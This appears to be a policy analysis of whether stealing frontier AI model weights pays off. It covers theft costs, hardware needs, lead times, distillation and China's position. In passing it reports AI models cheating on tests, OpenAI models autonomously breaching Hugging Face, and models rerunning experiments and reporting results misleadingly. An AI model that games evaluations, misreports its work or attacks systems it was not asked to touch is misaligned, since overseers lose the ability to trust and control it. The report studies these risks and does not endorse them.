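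GLM-5.2 fits this pattern. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.3 warrant similar caution. Yicai Global's *China's Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models* gives the model's score on a test of long software projects as 66.9%, against 74% for Claude Opus 5, which was less than a month old at the time.

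Other problems make open models look worse than they are. Models do better with suitable instructions, tools and settings, but testers rarely have time to find the best ones for every model. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Some testers rent open models from outside hosting companies, and poor hosting may exaggerate the gap, according to the LessWrong analysis. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published results.

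Test results also depend on how much text a model may generate while working on a task, which testers count in tokens, or fragments of words. When Lyptus raised the limit from two million tokens to ten million, the length of task GPT-5.3 Codex could handle rose from about 3 hours to more than 10. A fixed limit therefore understates what any model could do for a user willing to let it run longer. Since open models cost less per token, a limit in dollars would favour them more than a limit in tokens does. On the tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

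Cheating can raise a model's test scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 carried out multi-stage attacks when the security company Irregular tested it in October, but broke its instructions in separate tests. Closed models cheat too, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. It is hard to say whether undetected cheating raises scores more for open models or closed ones.

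Tuning for public benchmarks looks like the largest of these biases, so the true gap is probably wider than the published averages. Epoch's figures also leave out unreleased models. If a company has spent three months using a model better than anything on sale, a thief who takes it gains those three months on top of the measured lag.

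## What it costs to steal a model and to run one

Breaking in to steal a model can cost anywhere from a few thousand dollars for a lone hacker to a billion dollars for a state operation. Running costs differ less between a stolen model and a free one, because models of the same size need much the same chips. But whoever runs a stolen model has to do more of the work himself and keep it secret.

### Five classes of attacking operation

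RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, insiders |
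| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

These budgets limit what an attacker can spend. The actual cost of stealing a set of weights depends on the developer's defences. If those defences stop every OC3 operation but not every OC4 one, the cheapest successful theft costs between $1 million and $10 million, plus the use of any staff and equipment the attacker already has.

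In the invented example, the state stood to gain $600 million from a six-month lead. A $10 million attempt would be worth making if its chance of success were more than one in sixty. A full $1 billion operation would lose money even if it succeeded, unless it also obtained later models or other secrets. The criminals' $300,000 would not cover a full OC3 budget.

RAND also asked experts how likely each class of attacker is to succeed at 38 kinds of attack. For bribing or recruiting an employee, for example, they gave OC2 a chance of at most 20% and OC3 a chance of 60–80%. These scores make theft look easier than it is, because they are for attacks on an average technology company with basic security, and an attack counts as a success if it only gets the attacker closer to the weights. If a theft takes three separate steps and each works 70% of the time, the theft succeeds about a third of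 the time.

### Where the four kinds of thief fall

China can presumably mount operations in the top class. Most other states with capable intelligence services belong in OC4, though at least Russia could probably go higher. Criminal groups range from OC2 to OC3.

Terrorists are harder to place. RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3, but that class is very mixed, and RAND scored each kind of attack by whichever member of the class is best at it. A terrorist group therefore shares a score with professional hackers whose skills it may not have. Most terrorist groups also lack the money. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) draws on a study of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in today's money. The Japanese cult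 Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million, more than an OC4 budget, but it spent this on developing sarin rather than on hacking.

Insiders don't fit a scale based on money. A senior researcher who decides to take the weights has almost no budget but already has much of the access that an outside group would spend months trying to get. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

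### Why one more operation is cheap for a state

RAND warns that adding up the costs of an attack's parts greatly overstates what a state pays for one more attack, because the state has already built its tools and can reuse them. For example, a way of breaking into the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but that comes to $50,000 per target if the state uses it against ten targets. The saving is limited because each use might reveal the flaw to someone who can fix it.

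The fixed costs of a state cyber programme are very large. The US defence department plans to spend nearly $20.5 billion on cyberspace activities in the 2027 budget year, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, though much of that goes on defence. A $10 million operation is about 0.05% of that budget. North Korea spends far less, an alleged $400 million to $800 million a year according to RAND, but $10 million is still only 1–3% of that.

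A state that steals weights mainly gives up the other work its hackers could have done. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so for one of them, stealing weights only has to be worth more than the least useful operation it would otherwise run. A gang of ten that spends several months on an AI company gives up most of a year's income from other crimes.

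### AI agents and the cost of breaking in

Much of these budgets goes to skilled labour, and AI agents can now do some of that work. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked over a weekend without human direction. According to Hugging Face, they carried out tens of thousands of actions, reached some internal datasets and took several credentials. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for a test.

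Hugging Face concluded that such tools lower the cost of a broad, patient campaign. Its own case supports that, since nobody had told the models to attack the company. But the case isn't evidence that stealing frontier weights has become cheap. The models used what OpenAI called a substantial amount of computing power, and they were better at hacking than any model a thief could download. Hugging Face still caught them within days, and with AI's help it analyzed the break-in in hours instead of the usual days.

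One attempt at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. At $46 an attacker can afford many attempts, but GLM-5.2 completed only 11 of the 32 steps on average, according to TechInformed.

RAND drew up its classes in 2024, so a given budget probably buys more now than its experts assumed. Small groups may benefit most from AI, because they are short of skilled people. AI is less of a substitute for a state's other advantages, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. Free models may therefore make better weights cheaper to steal, while also reducing the gain from stealing them.

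### How many chips a large model needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights are in the fast memory of the chips that do the arithmetic, so their size sets the minimum number of chips. Moonshot AI publishes Kimi K3 with most of its weights stored in four bits, or half a byte, each. At that size, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. A typical recent AI chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, so eight chips should be enough to hold them.

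In practice, eight chips are slightly too few. They hold 1.54 terabytes, but the download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The file is that large because it also contains scaling factors and stores some parts more precisely. The model also needs working memory to keep track of the text it is processing.

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a free program for running models, says that K3 barely fits on a machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each. With the 192-gigabyte B200, it needs at least 16 chips. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the guide to a rival program, lists 16 H200s or 32 of the older H100s and has instructions for chips from AMD and Huawei. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more chips for serving many users efficiently.

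K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each fragment of text. Its layers contain 896 small networks, called experts, and a selector picks 16 of them for each fragment. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but saves no memory, because any expert might be needed for the next fragment.

A thief can rent the chips instead of buying them. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) describes running the model on 32 rented H100s for $64 an hour. Hyperstack rents out chips, so it has an interest in making this look easy, and the price is for spare capacity that it can take back. At that rate, a month would cost about $46,000, and an OC2 budget of $10,000 would last six and a half days. Buying 32 H100s at the $40,000 each that Zhang gives would cost nearly $1.3 million, not counting the servers to put them in.

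A stolen closed model might need more chips or fewer, since the leading companies keep their models' sizes secret. The number also depends on how the weights are stored. Moonshot trained K3 to work well with four-bit weights, but a model of the same size stored at two bytes per parameter would take up 5.6 terabytes. The thief could compress it, but that might make it worse.

Models this large don't fit on a home computer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open models small enough for a single gaming graphics card performed as well as the frontier models of six months to a year earlier. That estimate is more than a year old, and the largest open models are now far too big for such cards. K3's file is nearly fifty times the size of a top gaming card's memory. Smaller models need less, and a reader commenting on Hugging Face's account of the breach claimed that GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's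 Spark desktop computers. Someone with only a gaming card gains nothing from stealing a frontier model unless they can also get the chips to run it.

### What the price of a task shows

AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per hacking task, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. The same study found a much larger gap between DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

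These figures are what a customer would pay at the developers' advertised prices, not what it costs to run either model. A closed model's price may include a large profit and some of the cost of research, neither of which a thief pays. An open model's price may be low because the developer wants users, or because it keeps its chips busy by serving many customers at once. AISI ran the open models through other companies, and notes that the real cost may differ. The comparison also leaves out any task that the open model sometimes failed, and a stolen model would be most useful for those tasks.

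Running a model privately can cost far more than buying access to it. In a report posted on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, a user who ran K3 on 16 H200s got about 17 tokens a second with one request at a time and 147 with 54 requests at once. Even at the $2 an hour that Hyperstack charged for each older H100 chip, a million tokens would cost about $530 with one request and $60 with 54, compared with the $15 Moonshot charges per million output tokens. The user's setup was far from the best possible, and its total output per second was still rising as he added requests. Hackers who run many agents at once could bring the cost down, but someone with an occasional question would pay for chips that mostly sit idle.

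This makes a stolen model more expensive to run than a free one of the same size. A criminal group that uses a free model can pay a hosting company by the token. It can't give stolen weights to a hosting company without showing them to outsiders, so it has to pay for the whole set of chips. Six months on Hyperstack's 32 H100s would cost about $280,000, nearly all of the $300,000 the criminals in the example stood to gain. The state could easily afford it. A thief who insists on privacy would need his own chips for a free model too, so the extra cost to him is small.

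### Running a model that nobody published

Along with K3's weights, Moonshot released a technical report, fast code for the model's unusual parts and tools for running agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Even with that help, vLLM's developers had to redesign how their program stores earlier text, because K3 keeps track of it in two different ways. The user with 16 H200s found that vLLM's version for K3 took up too much memory on his chips, so he switched to SGLang, which worked after two fixes.

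A thief who takes only the weights of a closed model gets no instructions or software for running it. Opinions vary widely on how much this matters. In the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one respondent estimates that making use of the weights would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the design contains. The upper figure assumes that the thief has to reinvent those ideas from a list of numbers. The respondent calls this assumption unrealistic, because anyone who can steal the weights can probably steal important parts of the code as well.

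AI can also do much of the programming. Moonshot reports that, late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on speeding up its low-level code. A thief can download K3 and use it to work on the stolen model. For a competent team, the delay is therefore more likely to be weeks or months than years. That is still a significant loss when the lead is short. If a six-month lag closes steadily, one month of setup uses up 31% of the advantage.

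Secrecy makes the work slower. The H200 user could post his error messages and discuss them with strangers, but a thief who did so might expose the theft. He also has to hide the model from customers, new recruits and anyone else who might recognise it. If he rents chips, the cloud company has a record of the account and the payments. A state with its own data centres avoids most of this risk, and someone who downloads a free model has no theft to hide.

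## What a stolen model offers that no open model can

A free model already gives its user privacy and freedom from refusals. Stolen weights could also give a thief abilities that no company has released, speed up his own AI research, or help him find weaknesses in a model that a rival relies on. The evidence is strongest for the benefit of stealing an unreleased model. Faster research could matter far more in the long run, but today's models don't seem to speed it up enough to give a stolen model much advantage over a free one.

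### Models that a company keeps to itself

Published estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones count from the day the closed model is released. Epoch AI lists models by release date, and the LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* measures the lag behind OpenAI's o1-preview from its release. By then a company's own staff may have been using the model for weeks or months, and a thief who takes it early gains that time on top of the published lag.

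An early theft of Claude Mythos Preview would have given the thief months of extra access. According to Anthropic's system card (the technical report that comes with a new model), staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but gave it only to selected partners for defending software. The public got nothing comparable from Anthropic until Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, three and a half months after staff began using the early version of Mythos Preview.

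Free models took even longer to catch up with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on Epoch's hacking index in August. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as the later Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. So Mythos Preview was probably ahead of every free model for at least six months after Anthropic's staff began using it, and perhaps for nine.

A stolen model's total advantage grows with the square of the time open models lag behind it. At Epoch's pace of 14 points a year, a six-month lag gives an advantage of 21 point-months. Adding three and a half months raises that to about 53, but a thief gets all of that extra time only by taking the model as soon as the staff start using it.

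Other companies restrict new models too. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind alongside Claude Mythos as models that went only to selected organisations in the first five months of 2026. The delay can be short. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI gave the model to trusted partners on 26 June, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. OpenAI's own staff must have had the model earlier. The company was running training experiments for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, by 20 July, and the public could use it by early October. A thief who broke in that July might have got an unfinished version more than two months before release.

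### What early access is worth

In April, Mythos Preview could do things that no released model could. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so reliably. However, nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's defences.

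A hacker gains more from having such a model early than from getting the same ability later. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had a tool as good. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that defenders used it in the first weeks to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and that fixing the flaws became slower than finding them. A thief who had the model in March could have searched the same software before the defenders started, whereas someone who downloads an equally good free model in November will find many of those flaws already fixed.

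Nobody can buy access to a model before its developer offers it, or distil it without seeing its answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that frontier companies could make it hard for rivals to keep up through distillation by reserving their best models for themselves and a few customers.

Even after a model is released, its weights may contain capabilities that customers can't use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and kept Mythos 5, which has fewer, for trusted partners. Many of Fable 5's safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that act as filters outside the model. A thief who took Fable 5's weights without the classifiers would therefore have most of what Anthropic was keeping from the public. Companies may also hold a version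 with no safeguards for testing, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Customers can also lose access overnight. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut everyone out until the end of the month, but a stolen copy would have kept working.

The models most worth stealing are likely to be the best guarded. On 7 August, after early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required its researchers to run the model in more secure environments. Any thief who hacks could use such a model, but stealing one before release probably takes a capable state or an insider. Stealing a model before release would add little value if companies released their models within weeks of finishing them, or if the thief needed longer than that to get the stolen one running.

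### Why faster research could outlast the lag

Most uses of a stolen model lose their advantage once a free model can do the same job. AI research may be an exception. If a thief has his own AI developers, the stolen model lets them write code and run experiments faster than a free one would, so they find better ways to train models sooner. The thief keeps those improvements when free models catch up with the stolen one. If he has used them to build a better model that speeds up his research further, his lead could grow.

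The gain depends on how much faster research goes with the stolen model than with the free one. Let s be the speed with the stolen model and f the speed with the free one, where 1 is the speed without any AI. If the free model catches up steadily over L months, the thief gains (s − f)L/2 months of unaided progress. Banerjee imagines a stolen model that makes research five times as fast. If the free model makes it twice as fast and is six months behind, the thief gains nine months. If the stolen model instead makes research 2.2 times as fast, with the same free model, the thief gains about 18 days.

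A fivefold speed-up would be hard to achieve. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a job that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If AI did 80% of the research instantly, the remaining 20% would still take as long as before, so the work could go at most five times faster. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Its engineers now merge eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain.

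### What developers report about their own research

Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Progress also speeds up less than output does, because testing promising ideas at scale takes computing power. Anthropic estimated that the model less than doubled the pace of overall progress, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain the company saw.

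Those figures allow a rough estimate. If the speed of progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' output, and doubling that speed takes 40 times the output, then four times the output makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. Even if a free model were no help at all, a thief with a six-month lead would gain less than a month of unaided progress. If the free model doubled researchers' output, the thief would gain about two weeks.

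This rough estimate is for a model from early 2026, and AI has taken on more of the work since. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' effort for every day of human work. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later rounds of training for a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. But people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and OpenAI judged that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

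The models are best at tasks with a clear goal and a way to score the results. By April 2026, Mythos Preview could make a small training program run about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another Anthropic project, AI agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic says large gaps remain when a model has to choose the goals itself.

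These companies want customers and investors to believe that their models are useful, so they may overstate the gains. They also have reason to report that a model is below a danger threshold, because crossing one could bring extra restrictions.

### An outside test

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether a model could do a whole research project alone. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a new method for the later rounds of training. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

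On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. That fell to 15% after the researchers accounted for how much it slowed training, and even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got better scores by chance, then reported the results misleadingly. Anyone using them for research would have to check everything they reported, which would take some of the time they save. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper in training, did not fully match the human result either.

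This is good evidence that a thief couldn't steal one of these models and leave it to do his research. It also limits the advantage of a stolen model over a free one at this task, because a free model can't do much worse than the best closed model if that model achieves only 15% of the gain unaided. But the experiment covers only one research problem, and it is less informative about a thief with good researchers who set the direction and use the model as an assistant. The developers' own figures are more relevant to him, and they suggest a modest gain.

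### What a thief needs for research

A model that greatly sped up research inside Anthropic might do less for a thief, because the thief would have fewer chips. Epoch AI notes that AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments, and that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Running AI agents also takes chips. The median OpenAI researcher now uses agents worth more than $600 a day at customer prices, so 100 such researchers would use more than $60,000 worth a day. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked researchers to imagine a company with abundant AI workers and enough extra computing power to run them. Stealing a model's weights would not provide that computing power.

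Discoveries made with a stolen model might not stay exclusive to the thief for long, because rivals often reproduce an advance within months. A small academic team nearly matched AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. The thief's research could therefore stay valuable after free models catch up, but probably not for years.

For a thief who wants a model for research, an account with the developer can't fully replace the weights. Willison, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's policy of making Fable 5 less effective at work on building frontier models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of use and later agreed to tell users when it happened. Someone running a stolen copy could avoid such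 limits or train them away.

Only a thief with skilled AI researchers and plenty of chips could use a stolen model this way, which rules out nearly all criminals and terrorists. Such a thief might gain even more by stealing the developer's training methods. The weights would seem to add little to research if similar teams progressed equally fast with the best closed model and the best free one. They could become much more valuable if a developer's newest model doubled the overall pace of its research while free models still helped much less.

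### Finding weaknesses in a rival's model

A state might also steal a model because a rival uses it. If the rival's army relies on a closed model to summarize reports, or its companies rely on one to write software, anyone who knows when that model makes mistakes has an advantage over them.

A customer with an account sees only the model's answers. Someone with the weights can run any number of trials without the developer seeing them, and can also examine the calculations that produce each answer, as Anthropic does when it studies its own models. That should make it easier to learn what the model misses and what kinds of input mislead it.

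A free model of equal ability doesn't fully replace a stolen copy for finding weaknesses in a rival's model, because it has different weights and will make some different mistakes. Knowledge of a weakness stays valuable for as long as the rival keeps using the model and the weakness remains, regardless of how far open models lag behind the frontier.

Still, the weights are only part of the system the rival uses, which also includes classifiers, monitoring and people who check the model's work. When researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. A thief who held the weights would have known nothing about that classifier. An army might also retrain the model for its own purposes or move to a newer version, and the stolen weights would then differ from the ones it uses. Even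 if a weakness remains, a thief can exploit it only by getting the right input to the model.

Open models can stand in for some of this study. Many models share some faults because developers build them in similar ways and train them on similar text, so a trick that works on an open model sometimes works on a closed one. A thief could practise on Kimi or GLM in private, then try the most promising tricks through an ordinary account. If the rival uses an open model, the thief can download the same weights instead of stealing them.

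Intelligence services whose rivals depend on closed models for important work have the most to gain from stealing the weights. The weights might also help a criminal who wants to fool a company's model, but trial and error through the company's website is much easier. Developers could measure how much the weights add by giving them to one team of testers, giving another team only an account and some open models, and comparing the weaknesses each finds. If the second team did nearly as well, or if most of the first team's discoveries stopped working at the next update, there would be little reason to steal a model to find its weaknesses.

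## States with strong AI companies of their own: China

China's companies make the free models that every other thief would use instead, so the Chinese state has the best alternative to a stolen American model. It also has the money, hackers and engineers to make full use of a theft. A released American model would add little to its everyday work, but an unreleased one, or the methods behind it, could be very valuable to a few secret programmes.

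### The models China already has

The Chinese state can use any model that Chinese companies have published, and probably some that they haven't. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 but didn't publish the weights until November, and its staff must have had the model before the release. Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba seemed to be leaning further toward closed releases. The best Chinese model may therefore at times be one whose weights haven't been published.

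A few weeks of early access matter because the advantage from theft grows with the square of the lag. Suppose a new American model is six months ahead of the best free one, and models on both sides gain 14 points a year. Over the six months until free models catch up, the thief's advantage adds up to 21 point-months. If the Chinese state can use domestic models two months before their weights come out, the lag falls to four months and the advantage to about nine point-months. Stealing the American model three months before its release would lengthen the lag to seven months and raise the advantage to about 29 point-months.

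Most civil work and surveillance doesn't need the best model. A ministry sorting complaints or a police force searching messages can retrain Kimi or Qwen on its own data and use it openly. A stolen model would have to stay hidden, so the state couldn't give it to millions of officials or let companies sell it. It would also need retraining to follow the party line. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model's answers in Chinese matched about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English.

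Military researchers have also worked with free models, including weak ones. In 2024, a group that included researchers from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science described a military intelligence chatbot built on a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, which was far from the best model even then. Meta's licence banned military use, but the company could not take the weights back. In early 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a self-driving military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model. Because one was a research project and the other a manufacturer's display, they show interest in free models but not how much the army relies on them.

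The US Defense Department's list of companies with links to the Chinese military is weaker evidence. Michigan Public's *China hits back at U.S. sanctions* (2026) reports that the department added Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026, and that Baidu called this "totally baseless". Such links don't show that the Chinese military uses either company's models, but if it wants them, it doesn't need to steal them.

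### Why China could still gain the most

China is competing with the United States, and a free model can't do much to improve its relative position because American defenders can download the model on the same day as Chinese hackers. A stolen copy of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 would have given the hackers a head start.

China can also afford to attempt a theft. A $10 million operation with a one-in-four chance of success would break even on nine point-months if China valued each at about $4.3 million, well below the $20 million in the invented example of a state in a race. A $1 billion operation is harder to justify, because even if it were certain to succeed, the 29 point-months from an unreleased model would have to be worth about $35 million each to break even.

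Chinese engineers could also use stolen weights to train their own models. They could see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which provides much more information for training another model than the finished text does. They could also read the model's full reasoning, which closed companies often hide or shorten. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning from the outside. Moonshot could have recorded that reasoning directly if it had the weights.

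*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a newer RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to create them. A criminal group would have little use for that knowledge, but Moonshot or DeepSeek could apply it to their next models.

### Too few chips

American export controls limit which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. In April, Epoch AI estimated that many Chinese developers had roughly a tenth of the frontier companies' computing power. Stolen weights partly make up for this shortage, because the American developer has already done the final training run and the experiments that led up to it.

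If the stolen model is about the size of Kimi K3, running one copy would take 16 or 32 chips, which an intelligence service could easily find. Offering it to a whole industry would take many thousands, and Chinese companies are short of chips for their own customers. A stolen model could replace a domestic one of the same size without using more chips. But it might be larger, and its developer probably designed it for other hardware. Instructions for running K3 on Huawei's chips are public, but the thief would have to work out how to run the stolen model on them.

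A shortage of chips can also make a better model more valuable. In the July tests, the best closed models completed a simulated network attack six or seven times as often as Kimi K3. If each attempt takes the same computing power, K3 uses six or seven times as much per success. An agency with a fixed number of chips could therefore complete many more attacks with a stolen closed model. That advantage has probably shrunk since Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

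Dependence on foreign chips also makes getting caught more damaging. Epoch AI expects that Chinese companies could get more computing power by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud. The Decoder reports that US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia's export-controlled GB300 chips. If the United States proved a theft of weights and responded by closing these routes, China might lose more computing power than the stolen model had saved.

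### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation gives Chinese companies a cheaper way to learn from American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies went through resellers that spread the traffic over thousands of accounts and replaced any that it banned.

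Most of the questions were about programming, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude write politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it has reasons to play up the story. But its evidence is fairly specific. It matched details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers.

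In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies that Anthropic had accused of distilling American models. The agencies wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker charge than saying that the government directed the campaigns. Still, a government that knows its companies are getting much of what they want through distillation has less reason to risk stealing model weights.

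Two of the advisory's claims are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released it in September 2025, months after R1. They also write that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Fable 5 had gone on sale only five weeks before Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July, and the June shutdown took up more than two of those weeks. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable 5's answers could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training.

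The Associated Press (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory's claims groundless, accused the United States of "double standards" and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington suppressed Chinese AI companies. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The Commerce Ministry also said distillation was common practice, including among American companies.

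Distillation is indeed a common technique. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google, which distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash. Academics also distil companies' models. But the American complaint is mainly about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service, so Google's distillation of its own models doesn't rebut it.

### How much distillation gives, and what it misses

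Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax might have got 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude. Even at $25 per million tokens, that would cost $2.5 million, a quarter of the largest budget in RAND's fourth class of operations. A company that copies a model this way needs chips to train on the answers, but it doesn't have to break into anything. Some purposes can require far less data. About four billion tokens can pass on much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1.

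Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, which narrows a tenfold disadvantage in computing power without removing it. A model also has to learn some of its reasoning by trial and error, and its developer must build the exercises for this and pay to run them. The agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy therefore seems too strong, even if the copying is as extensive as they allege.

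Distillation also can't easily copy abilities that the developer blocks. Anthropic's filters stop customers from getting advanced help with hacking, so Claude's answers contain few good examples of it. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but never completed the hardest stage of an attack on Chrome. With stolen weights, a company could generate those examples without the filters. But a few months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on network attacks, so Moonshot seems to have found another way to improve.

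Blocking distillation could make theft more attractive. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood described distillation as one of several Chinese methods of acquiring American AI, alongside traditional espionage, and warned that such methods tend to escalate. If American companies shut out the resellers, Chinese models might fall further behind. Stolen weights would then be worth more, and Chinese companies might ask their government for help.

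### What Linwei Ding took

The best-documented theft of AI secrets for Chinese companies was of information about computing infrastructure, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. During those months, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

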